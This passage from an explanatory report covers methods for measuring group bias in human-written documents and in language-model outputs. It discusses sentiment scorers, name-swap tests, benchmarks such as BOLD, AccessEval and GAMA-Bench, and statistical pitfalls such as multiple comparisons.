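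The follow-up also raised a question about how the original scorer treats informal titles. After the training, officers may have become less likely to use only formal titles with Black drivers, although this result was borderline. Some officers said they used informal titles to build rapport with Black drivers. The people who rated the original utterances generally heard such titles as disrespectful, but a driver might hear "bro" differently depending on who says it and how.

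### Sentiment word lists in diabetes notes

The Oakland researchers built their scorer from ratings of the kind of text they wanted to study. Bilotta and colleagues instead used SEANCE, an existing program that combines many word lists for sentiment and emotion, including VADER's. They applied it to 12,905 notes by 281 physicians about 1,562 patients with diabetes, and compared the notes by length and by eight types of words.

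Notes about Black patients contained more negative adjectives than notes about white patients (a coefficient of 0.07, compared with a baseline of 0.42 for white patients). They also contained slightly more words associated with fear and disgust. Notes about Hispanic patients had fewer positive adjectives, fewer verbs expressing trust and fewer words associated with joy.

The other comparisons showed no significant difference. These included positive adjectives in notes about Black patients, negative adjectives in notes about Hispanic patients, the length of the notes, and words about respect, politics or well-being. In total, 5 of the 18 comparisons with white patients were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Three were also significant at the 1% level.

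The wording probably did differ, but the reason is much less clear. The regression adjusted only for age, not for how ill the patients were. SEANCE's list for fear and disgust includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", all of which a doctor might need to describe a serious case. If the Black patients in this sample had more complications, accurate notes about them would contain more of these words. The researchers also scored whole notes, including medication lists and passages doctors had inserted from templates.

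To check their approach, Bilotta and colleagues asked 27 clinicians how strongly it would indicate racial bias if doctors used certain kinds of words more often for Black or Latino patients. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.6 for negative adjectives and 8.1 for words of fear and disgust. But the examples of negative adjectives in the question included "unkind" and "stupid", and the clinicians were not judging actual notes. The survey shows that clinicians would find such words worrying, but it doesn't show that the words SEANCE counted were of this kind. A more useful check would have clinicians read a sample of the notes without knowing the patients' race.

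### Stigmatising language in medical records

Many researchers avoid this problem by looking for stigmatising language, wording that may convey a negative judgement of the patient, such as "poor effort with pushing" in a note about a birth. This method is closer to measuring regard than to measuring overall tone.

Most early studies searched for fixed words. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. It was more common in notes about Black patients for every medical condition they studied.

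*Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published up to April 2022. Only one, by Sun and colleagues, measured how accurately its program detected stigmatizing language. The program searched for 15 descriptions, such as "agitated" and "not compliant", and used the context to classify each as negative or not. Its F1 score was 0.94. After adjustment, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their records.

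Detection gets harder when researchers look for attitudes instead of particular words. In *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024) had nurses and other researchers label 1,771 notes about births. The labellers' initial agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.4), and they resolved differences by discussion. The best classifier, a version of BERT trained on medical text, had an average F1 score of 0.78. It scored 0.90 for language about marginalised identities, such as an unnecessary mention that a patient is unemployed, but only 0.62 for language that questions a patient's honesty.

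Accuracy on ordinary notes may be lower still. Half of the examples used to develop and test the classifier contained the language it was built to detect, which is much rarer in practice. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of stigmatising sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both, 94% of the sentences it flags are stigmatising. If only 2% of sentences are stigmatising, that figure falls to 25%.

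Hulchafo and colleagues applied a classifier from this project to 206,248 notes about births. It detected stigmatising language in the records of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of white patients. The odds are therefore 1.22 to 1 and 0.88 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39, where 1 would mean no difference. The researchers then adjusted for progressively more circumstances.

| Language and group, compared with white patients | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, marital status, insurance and preferred language | Also adjusted for details of the birth |
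|---|---|---|---|
| Any stigmatising language, Black patients | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Any stigmatising language, Hispanic patients | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Marginalised identities, Black patients | 2.48 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Marginalised identities, Hispanic patients | 2.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| "Difficult patient" language, Black patients | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Any positive language, Black patients | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

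After adjustment, the gap in stigmatising language between Black and white patients shrank by more than half but remained statistically significant. The difference in "difficult patient" language was no longer significant, and none of the adjusted differences for Hispanic patients in the table were significant. The records of Asian and white patients did not differ significantly in the overall rate of stigmatising language, with or without adjustment.

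Whether the adjusted figures are fairer depends on what counts as bias. Doctors can only write that a patient is unmarried if she is, so adjusting for marital status makes sense to test whether doctors treat Black and white unmarried patients alike. But if the complaint is that doctors mention marital status when it is irrelevant to the patient's care, the unadjusted figure better shows which groups this affects most.

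The details of the birth include whether it was a caesarean, and this raises the same difficulty as the police searches. A caesarean gives doctors legitimate reasons to write different notes, but if bias affects who has one, adjusting for it removes part of the unequal treatment from the estimate. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2025) found that low-risk patients with stigmatising language in their notes had 1.36 times the odds of a caesarean after adjustment. The data can't show which came first. Disrespectful staff may have provided worse care, or a long and difficult labour may have led to both the operation and the stigmatising language.

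Black patients also had more positive language in their records. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may be compensating for bias, but say there is no direct evidence for this in health care. A simpler possibility is that staff wrote more about Black patients. The researchers checked whether a patient's notes contained any language of each type, so longer records were more likely to include both. The odds ratios for stigmatising language were similar when they analysed short and long hospital stays separately, but patients who stay equally long can still have very different amounts written about them.

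The most recent work on these notes is about finding examples with less effort. *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026) used 200 known examples to search for passages with similar meanings. Of the 93 closest matches, 64 (69%) were correct. Most of the correct matches were positive language, and only 2 of the 7 matches for "difficult patient" language were correct. The search can help researchers collect training examples, but nobody labelled the passages it did not return, so it is unknown how many examples it missed. The study did not compare groups of patients.

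Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) are working on a much larger comparison, described in *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*. They plan to analyse the notes of about half a million home health care patients, accounting for repeated notes by the same nurse or about the same patient, and expect to finish by April 2027.

### Recommendation letters and news coverage

Employers' documents are often easier to compare than medical notes, because many of them address the same question about people applying for the same job. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation for Male and Female Chemistry and Biochemistry Job Applicants* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) analysed 886 letters written for 235 men and 42 women applying for academic posts at one US university.

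The letters for men and women were more alike than different, but those for men contained more "standout" words, such as "outstanding" and "exceptional". A sentiment score could easily fail to show this difference, because "hard-working" and "exceptional" are both praise, though they may not impress a hiring committee equally. With only 42 women in the sample, the study could have missed other differences. A gap in praise is evidence of unequal treatment only if the applicants had similar records.

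In news coverage, the main difficulty is deciding how negative an article would normally be. *Covering Muslims* (Bleich and van der Veen, 2022) dealt with this by comparing about 257,000 articles that mentioned Muslims or Islam with a random sample of articles on all subjects. The articles came from 17 US newspapers from 1996 to 2016. The average article mentioning Muslims or Islam was more negative than 84% of the random sample.

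About 80% of the articles mentioning Muslims were negative, compared with roughly half of those mentioning Catholics, Jews or Hindus. The articles about Muslims were still more negative after the researchers took into account topics such as terrorism and foreign wars. These results are strong evidence that readers mostly saw Muslims in negative stories, but weaker evidence that journalists were hostile, because a sympathetic report about an attack on a mosque would also count as negative.

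### What an organisation can do with a gap

An organisation that finds a gap in its own documents has a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't use the gap to judge a single decision or employee. Averages over many documents can be fairly precise even when individual scores vary widely. Suppose appraisal scores in the invented company with the 0.12 gap have a standard deviation of 0.3, so that about two thirds fall within 0.3 of the average. With 200 appraisals of women and 200 of men, the margin of error for the gap is about 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For a manager who appraised five women and five men, the margin is about 0.37, so many fair managers would have gaps larger than 0.12 in one direction or the other.

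The company should first check the scorer's errors for each group and correct for them. If a gap remains, people who don't know the employees' gender should read a random sample of the appraisals and compare them with records of the work. Reading only the lowest-scoring appraisals could miss faint praise for good work, which may get a respectable score. The company should also look at who gets difficult assignments, promotions and pay rises, because adjusting for department or job level may have hidden unfairness in those decisions.

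If an employee complains about a particular appraisal, the company-wide gap may justify a closer look, but the complaint has to be judged on what the manager wrote, what the employee did and how the manager treated colleagues with similar records. The gap is more useful for deciding on changes that affect everyone, such as clearer appraisal criteria. Oakland's police department, for example, responded to its results by training all its staff instead of singling out the officers with the lowest scores.

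## Testing a language model by changing the group named in the prompt

Unequal treatment is easier to detect in a language model than in documents written by people, because researchers can give the model matched pairs of prompts. The result still depends on the prompts, the scorer and how researchers compare the scores.

### The procedure

Suppose managers in the invented company start drafting appraisals with a chatbot. The company could test the chatbot for gender bias like this:

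1. Write several prompts with a blank for the name, such as "Write a short appraisal of ___, who met every sales target but missed two deadlines."
2. Fill the blank with "Maria" in one version and "Mark" in the other. Using several names for each gender is safer, because a single name may also suggest an age, a social class or a nationality.
3. Generate many answers to each version, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
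4. Score the answers, after masking names and pronouns if the scorer might react to them.
5. Compare the scores for the two versions of each prompt, then average the results over all the prompts.

The company needs many answers because two appraisals of Mark can differ as much as an appraisal of Mark and one of Maria.

### What the swap leaves open

The two versions of a prompt differ only in the name or identity term, so that change must have caused any difference in the answers beyond random variation. The difference may still be fair, because some identity terms change what a truthful answer would be. For example, Huang and colleagues compared continuations of "Libya is" and "Iceland is". A model that mentions war more often for Libya isn't necessarily prejudiced against Libyans. Changing only a person's name avoids most of this problem, because being called Maria instead of Mark has no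 bearing on whether someone met a sales target.

Adding an identity term is also different from swapping one for another. "A deaf student" contains more information than "a student", and a helpful answer should use that information. "A hearing student" would be a closer match for "a deaf student", but people rarely write that, so the model might respond to the odd wording.

### Three ways to measure the difference

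The simplest measures are the difference in average score and the difference in the share of negative answers. Both can miss something. Suppose the chatbot writes five appraisals for each name, sorted here from the lowest score to the highest:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Maria | -0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
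| Distance between them | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The averages are identical, but Maria's appraisals vary by chance more than Mark's, which are all decent. The share of negative appraisals differs by 20 percentage points because one of Maria's five scores is below zero. If that score had been +0.01, the shares would have been identical too.

The 0.32 in the corner is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which Huang and colleagues used. It is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set. When both sets have the same number of scores, you can calculate it as in the table, by sorting both sets, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the absolute differences.

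For scores from 0 to 1, the scale that Huang and colleagues used, the same distance has another interpretation:

distance = average, over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, of |share of A's scores above the cut-off - share of B's scores above it|

Researchers therefore don't have to choose a cut-off. However, the distance has no direction. It would be 0.32 whichever name had the more erratic appraisals, and also if every one of Maria's appraisals scored 0.32 higher than Mark's, so researchers should report the averages alongside it. They should also compare it with the distance between two batches of answers to the same prompt, which is rarely exactly zero because of random variation.

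Huang and colleagues combined the distances from many prompts in two ways:

- Individual fairness: for each prompt, measure the distance between every two versions, then average over all pairs and prompts.
- Group fairness: pool each group's answers to all the prompts, measure the distance between each pool and the answers about all groups together, then average over the groups.

Lower numbers are better for both measures, but the two can give different results. Suppose a chatbot's responses to a prompt about teamwork have a sentiment score of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, and the scores are reversed for a prompt about leadership. The individual measure is 0.2, but the group measure is zero because each group's pool contains the same mixture of 0.4s and 0.6s. The group measure alone would miss a stereotype about leadership.

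### Bakers, accountants and a trade-off

Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for each type of identity term and filled them in with 29 occupations, 10 countries and 34 first names. They generated 1,000 continuations per version, which came to 290,000 sentences for the occupations alone. The distance between GPT-2's continuations about a baker and those about an accountant was 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale.

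They used three scorers in case one was biased: Google's commercial service, a BERT classifier, and a simple count of positive and negative opinion words. The scores correlated with human ratings of 100 sentences at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67 respectively. The word count was the least accurate, but it had the advantage of ignoring occupations and names.

The researchers also trained two models on news and Wikipedia articles, then tried to reduce the bias with further training. One method penalised a model when its internal representation of an opening changed too much after a swap. The other penalised only changes in the sentiment predicted from that representation. When people scored 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant, the second method had reduced the distance between the two sets of scores from 0.333 to 0.056. For Libya and Iceland, the distance fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

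As fairness improved, the continuations became less relevant to the prompt. In the model trained on news, the share that mentioned the prompt's occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4% under the strongest version of the second method. A model could get a perfect fairness score by ignoring the identity term, so a small distance is a good result only if the continuations still fit the prompt.

### How developers reported sentiment, and BOLD

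Early developers usually published such tests in the papers introducing their models, as with GPT-3 and Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia did the same for Megatron-Turing NLG, a large model they had trained without any measures against bias. They generated 800 texts from each prompt, such as "The Black person would be described as", and averaged the words' SentiWordNet scores. Texts about Black people had considerably more negative sentiment and less positive sentiment than those about Asian or white people. The developers concluded that nobody should deploy the model without countermeasures.

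They also listed each group's most distinctive adjectives, which are more informative than the averages. The list for Black people included "civil" and "equal", which may come from writing about civil rights, but also "lazy" and "stupid", which are much harder to excuse.

Such reports make models hard to compare. GPT-3's developers ranked racial groups by sentiment, while Megatron-Turing's developers published average word scores for different prompts. A shared set of prompts solves part of this problem. One of the best known is BOLD, by Dhamala and colleagues, which contains 23,679 prompts about 43 groups, including professions, genders, racial groups, religions and political ideologies. Each prompt is the first six to nine words of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the".

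These prompts are more natural than templates, but they aren't matched pairs. The sentences about Islam and Christianity cover different topics, so BOLD has some of the confounding that swapping removes. To limit this, Dhamala and colleagues used only sentences about actors for the gender prompts, so differences between men's and women's professions can't affect the result. They also used the rest of each Wikipedia sentence as a baseline. If Wikipedia is more negative about one group, a model that continues its sentences in the same tone hasn't added bias.

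Before scoring, the researchers replaced names with "Person" and terms such as "Buddhism" with "XYZ". They tested GPT-2, BERT and three versions of CTRL, and most showed larger biases than Wikipedia.

### From BOLD to a check for the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act calls for AI systems that avoid "unfair biases", but it doesn't specify a test for them. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for this principle and the Act's others. INSAIT (2024), a research institute in Sofia that helped develop the framework, announced it as free and open-source software.

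For bias in what a model writes, COMPL-AI combines three existing tests, including BOLD. It converts the BOLD results into one number:

score = 1 - (inequality in sentiment + inequality in toxicity + imbalance between male and female wording) / 3

The first two terms are Gini coefficients, which economists use to measure income inequality. A Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same value and rises as the values become less equal. For two groups with values *a* and *b*, it is |*a* - *b*| / (2(*a* + *b*)).

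Because the coefficient measures relative differences, it can give odd results. If 60% of the texts about one group were positive and 40% of those about another, the coefficient would be 0.10. If 0.4% of the texts about one group were toxic and 0.2% of those about the other, it would be 0.17. A difference of 2 toxic texts per 1,000 would therefore lower the score more than a difference of 200 positive texts per 1,000.

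The BOLD scores of the 12 models tested ranged only from 0.68 (Llama 2 7B and Yi 34B) to 0.76 (Claude 3 Opus). Readers can't tell from a score which group a model treated worse, or whether the problem was sentiment, toxicity or gendered wording. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

COMPL-AI then averages the BOLD score with those of the other two tests, which can distort the ranking. Claude 3 Opus got 0.86 overall and Llama 2 70B got 0.68. But the researchers couldn't run RedditBias on Claude, and Llama did worst on that test. On the remaining two tests, Llama averaged about 0.84, almost as high as Claude's 0.86.

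Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. It is better suited to finding problems than to certifying that a model complies with the law.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has also changed the law since then. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes line by line. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they postpone the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. They also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The wider legal basis should help organisations that compare real documents by group more than those that swap names in prompts, because swapping names requires no personal data.

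### Questions that mention a disability

*AccessEval* tests how chatbots answer questions that mention a disability. Its 234 neutral questions cover education, finance, health care, hospitality, media and technology. Each has nine further versions, each mentioning a different type of disability. For instance, "What should I know before going on a cruise?" becomes a question from "a traveler with Mobility Impairments".

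The researchers asked 21 models all the questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They scored each answer with VADER and the regard classifier, and had a language model rate its quality. The table shows how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the neutral version.

| Disability | Regard | VADER | Quality |
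|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 60.7% | 51.5% | 37.0% |
| Hearing | 60.8% | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| Speech | 56.5% | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Mobility | 63.4% | 61.6% | 42.1% |
| Neurological | 51.1% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Genetic and developmental | 54.4% | 51.4% | 41.1% |
| Learning | 58.7% | 49.3% | 37.1% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 52.1% | 55.7% | 36.2% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 47.3% | 43.7% | 37.2% |

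The 67.4% figure for hearing impairments is the share of pairs in which the score dropped, not the size of the drop, although *AccessEval* describes these answers as "over 67% more negative". If mentioning a disability made no difference, the disability version would still score lower in up to half of the pairs because of random variation. The VADER figure of 51.5% for vision is therefore barely above what chance could produce, while 67.4% for hearing is well above it.

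The quality figures need a different baseline. Quality ratings run from 1 to 10, so two answers can easily get the same rating, and chance alone would produce fewer drops in quality than in VADER scores. A figure of 40% for quality may therefore be as serious as 60% for VADER. The researchers also compared average scores and found significant drops on all three measures, but the percentages don't show how large those drops were.

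The measures often gave conflicting results. Hospitality questions had the highest share of drops for VADER (65.6%) but the lowest for regard (49.6%). Larger models' responses tended to lose less quality when a question mentioned a disability, but they did no better on tone or regard.

Lower tone is the weakest evidence of unfair treatment here. Honest advice for a wheelchair user planning a cruise should mention obstacles that other passengers can ignore. VADER also gives negative values to some clinical terms, which an answer may have to repeat. These terms probably don't explain the whole pattern, because they are common in questions about mental health, which had the fewest drops in tone.

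A fall in quality is harder to justify. Llama 3.1 8B recommended screen readers, which read text aloud, to people with hearing impairments, and captions to people who can't see them. Another answer recommended a non-existent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. A sentiment scorer would miss these mistakes if the wording was cheerful. But some disability questions are harder to answer than the neutral ones, so a lower rating may reflect a lack of specialised knowledge rather than prejudice, although the advice is equally bad for the person asking.

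### Language models as judges

For its quality ratings, *AccessEval* gave each question and answer to a language model, Qwen2.5 72B, with instructions for rating relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Language models used this way can assess things that a word list can't, at a fraction of the cost of human raters.

To check the judge, three people rated 1,200 answers using the same instructions. The correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.84. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.86, but cost more.

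A high correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores across all the answers can hide bias in the judge, so researchers should compare the two separately for each group, as with any other scorer. A judge can also miss a mistake that it would make itself, such as recommending the wrong device.

### Men and women who behave badly

Most tests of gender bias look for unfair treatment of women. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a bias against men in how chatbots respond to people who describe their own bad behaviour. Its test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 pairs of first-person stories. In one story, the narrator secretly listens to a partner's private recordings, admits to feeling insecure, and asks whether this reaction was reasonable.

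Language models wrote the stories without mentioning gender, and other models checked them for clues to it. The researchers removed unsuitable stories and added the genders last, so both versions of a story describe the same act in the same words. About half of the stories are about couples, with a girlfriend for a male narrator and a boyfriend for a female one. The rest are about public conflicts, such as disputes at work, and state only the narrator's gender.

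Gemini 3 Pro judged the answers. It counted condemning and sympathetic words, and rated qualities such as empathy and how fully each answer blamed the narrator. The table gives the average blame rating, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 62.6 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
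| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9 | 66.9 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.2 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1 | 38.7 | 63.8 | 54.5 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 51.7 | 46.5 |

Every model blamed men more in both types of conflict. The average gap was 23 points for couples and 6 for public conflicts. In the stories about couples, men also got more condemning words and less empathy. The GPT-5.4 version tested dates from March 2026, so these results are much more recent than those from *AccessEval*. They don't cover any Claude models or any models released in the second half of 2026.

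The judge could have caused some of this. Answers often contain phrases such as "your girlfriend", which reveal the narrator's gender, and the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same bias in its own answers. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons, but GPT-5.4 also blamed men more. More reassuringly, three people compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the narrators' gender, and the judge agreed with their majority on 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the quality measured.

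The results only partly support one possible defence of the gap, that the same act is more threatening when a man does it to a woman. This is plausible for physical coercion, but much less so for listening to recordings. In line with this defence, the gaps in condemning words and in how serious the answer made the situation sound were largest for minor violence. But the gap in blame was smallest there (19 points) and largest for invasion of privacy (26 points).

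The results also don't show which gender got the better advice. Si and colleagues chose stories in which the narrator had clearly done something wrong, so the harsher answer may often be the right one. If so, women got the worse advice, because the chatbots made excuses for them.

More capable models were not fairer. Among small versions of Qwen3, the blame gap for couples grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 26 in one about 13 times its size. However, the smallest model rarely blamed anyone, which limited how large its gap could be. A version that reasons before answering had a larger gap for couples than an ordinary version of the same size (38 points compared with 26), but a smaller gap for public conflicts (7 compared with 13).

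### Whose gender makes the difference

In the stories about couples, the narrator and the partner both switch gender, so the models may be harsher either on men or on anyone who wrongs a woman. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated these explanations using 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, with a man or a woman as the narrator, in conflict with a man or a woman.

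Four models then judged whether the narrator was to blame: GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 32B and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Changing a gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, but most changes favoured women. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

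In one post, the narrator had refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models classified him as not at fault when the partner was a man, but three classified him as at fault when the partner was a woman. Llama generated a response accusing him of putting his financial concerns above her ambitions.

Sharma and colleagues' regression uses the logarithm of the odds, so the two effects can be added. On that scale, the other person's gender accounts for 74% to 92% of the difference between a man in conflict with a woman and a woman in conflict with a man. If the models in GAMA-Bench behave similarly, most of their 23-point gap comes from the gender of the person who was wronged, not the gender of the person who wronged them. The gap is much smaller in public conflicts, where only the narrator's gender changes, which fits this explanation, although those stories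 also differ in other ways.

The harsher verdicts may have been right. The models excused the narrator in 75% to 96% of cases. When a model switched from excusing the narrator to blaming them because the other person was made a woman, Reddit users were more likely than usual to have blamed the narrator too. Part of the problem may therefore be that models are too forgiving towards people who treat men badly.

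A company that uses a chatbot to handle complaints between employees should therefore test all four combinations of gender for the complainant and the accused. If it changed only the gender of the accused, it could miss the larger bias, which depends on the gender of the complainant.

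## How results change with the sample, the settings and the statistics

If a company repeated a test of its chatbot with a different sentiment scorer, different prompts or just a new batch of answers, the gap in scores between groups could shrink, disappear or reverse. A single measured gap is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone has checked how much it varies with these changes.

### Choices that can reverse a result

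Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had GPT-2 continue prompts about different groups and changed one part of the test at a time. They divided one group's average score by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. Each of these choices affected the conclusion:

- Measure: when GPT-2 wrote 50 tokens per prompt instead of 10, the toxicity of texts about women rose from 1.07 to 1.43 times that of texts about men. The sentiment ratio hardly changed.
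- Scorer: texts about women were slightly more positive than texts about men according to VADER (1.03), but slightly less positive according to a DistilBERT classifier (0.94).
- Temperature: texts of 10 tokens were more toxic about men at a temperature of 0.6 and more toxic about women at 1.0.
- Sample: GPT-2 wrote 20 texts per prompt. Counting only the most toxic one, texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as those about European Americans. Counting the ten most toxic, the ratio was 1.05.
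- Prompts: with 10 tokens per text, the toxicity ratio of women to men was 1.07 for BOLD's Wikipedia openings and 1.27 for simple templates such as "The woman is the most".

The effect of the scorer can also depend on the prompts. The next table gives the ratio of women's to men's sentiment in 10-token texts generated by GPT-3.

| Prompts | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.25 | 0.98 |
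| Templates | 0.98 | 1.39 |

With BOLD, only VADER shows a clear advantage for women. With the templates, only DistilBERT does.

Some of these contradictions come from weak tools. Akyürek and colleagues say their DistilBERT model was trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, so it may have scored sentiment poorly. Ratios also exaggerate small differences when both averages are near zero. Average scores of 0.05 and 0.04 give the same ratio, 1.25, as 0.50 and 0.40. This probably explains the most extreme result, in which texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens but 3.8 times as toxic at 40. BOLD prompts rarely lead to toxic text, so a few toxic texts can produce a huge ratio. The ratios also have no margins of error, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

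Later research has found no general rule for how temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, affects bias. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased models' agreement with biased statements about Nepali society from 0.36 to 0.43. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the same change reduced the rate of biased code from about 0.51 to 0.43 for one model and made little difference for another. *DIF* (2025) reports that changing the temperature produced mostly noise. A company should therefore test its chatbot at the temperature its staff will use.

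### Twenty-eight comparisons from thirty prompts

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues' audit of career advice shows how easily a test can produce a few significant results. They put 30 requests for advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request had eight versions, one for every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant user. Each model answered each version once, giving 240 answers per model.

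Eight identities form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated a p-value, the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the measured one if identity made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%.

None of GPT-4's differences in sentiment was significant. Its largest published gap was 0.12, between older and younger US-born men (p = 0.164). Llama's answers to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower than its answers to younger immigrant men, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Its gap between older immigrant women and younger US-born men was larger, at 0.24, but not significant (p = 0.070).

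With a 5% threshold, 28 comparisons produce 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false alarms on average if no real differences exist. One barely significant result out of 28 is therefore about what chance would produce. The researchers also compared hedging, politeness and negative tone, which brings the total to 112 comparisons per model and 5.6 expected false alarms.

GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger US-born men (p = 0.012) and younger immigrant men (p = 0.033) than with older US-born women. Both comparisons use the same 30 answers to older US-born women, so the two results are not independent. If GPT-4 happened to hedge unusually little in those answers, that would affect all seven comparisons that use them.

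The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of chatbots for library users, made nine comparisons at a time and required a p-value below 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056. With 28 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0018, and none of the p-values above would pass. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues reported uncorrected values because they considered the study exploratory, and called for others to repeat it.

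The Bonferroni correction tries to prevent even one false alarm, so it misses more real gaps than the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Large, consistent differences easily remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares the emotional tone of models' responses to headlines across demographic groups. Of 281 significant differences, 276 remained significant after this correction, including all 84 between Black and white people.

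Making fewer comparisons is better still. The career audit varied only three things, so it could have made three planned comparisons per measure, each using all 240 answers. Averaging the published figures this way gives Llama a sentiment score of 0.73 for men and 0.65 for women, and GPT-4 a hedging rate of 0.68 for younger users and 0.48 for older ones. The published averages aren't enough to determine whether these gaps are statistically significant, but the gaps are worth testing in a new study.

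### A result that depends on the statistical test

In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) wrote 14 requests, such as one to describe a brave leader. Each request had eight versions that named a racial or ethnic category and one that named none. Three GPT models each answered every version once, which gave 378 answers. The average sentiment score was highest for European people (0.60) and lowest for Indigenous Australians (0.28) and Middle Eastern people (0.27). Answers to the versions that named no category averaged 0.35.

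The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. The result was just significant (p = 0.042). But this test works best when scores form a bell-shaped pattern around their averages, and these scores did not, partly because every neutral answer counted as exactly zero. The researchers then replaced each score with its rank among all 378 scores and repeated the test, and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.145).

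Neither version is clearly right, and the evidence seems weak either way. A researcher who published only the first test would have made the evidence look stronger.

The analysis of variance also can't identify which groups differ. The nine conditions form 36 pairs, and no pair differed significantly after correction for that many comparisons. The gap between European people and Indigenous Australians is significant without correction (p = 0.005), but the researchers chose that pair after seeing the data and warn readers not to treat the difference as confirmed. Picking a large gap from 36 pairs and testing it as if it were the only comparison raises the chance of a false positive well above 5%.

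Even a reliable gap would not have shown prejudice here, because the subject matter may be responsible, as it may be for Gopher's low scores for "White". Answers about Indigenous Australians are likely to mention colonisation.

### Why a thousand answers may be worth only a few hundred

Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, and neither are remarks from the same traffic stop, but standard tests treat them as independent. If the invented company generated 1,000 appraisals of Maria and 1,000 of Mark from one prompt, it would know very precisely how the chatbot responds to that prompt, but almost nothing about how it responds to other prompts.

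Suppose the company uses 30 prompts and generates 50 pairs of appraisals from each, or 1,500 pairs. If the gaps within a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula shows how much a naive analysis overstates the evidence:

1 + (pairs per prompt - 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

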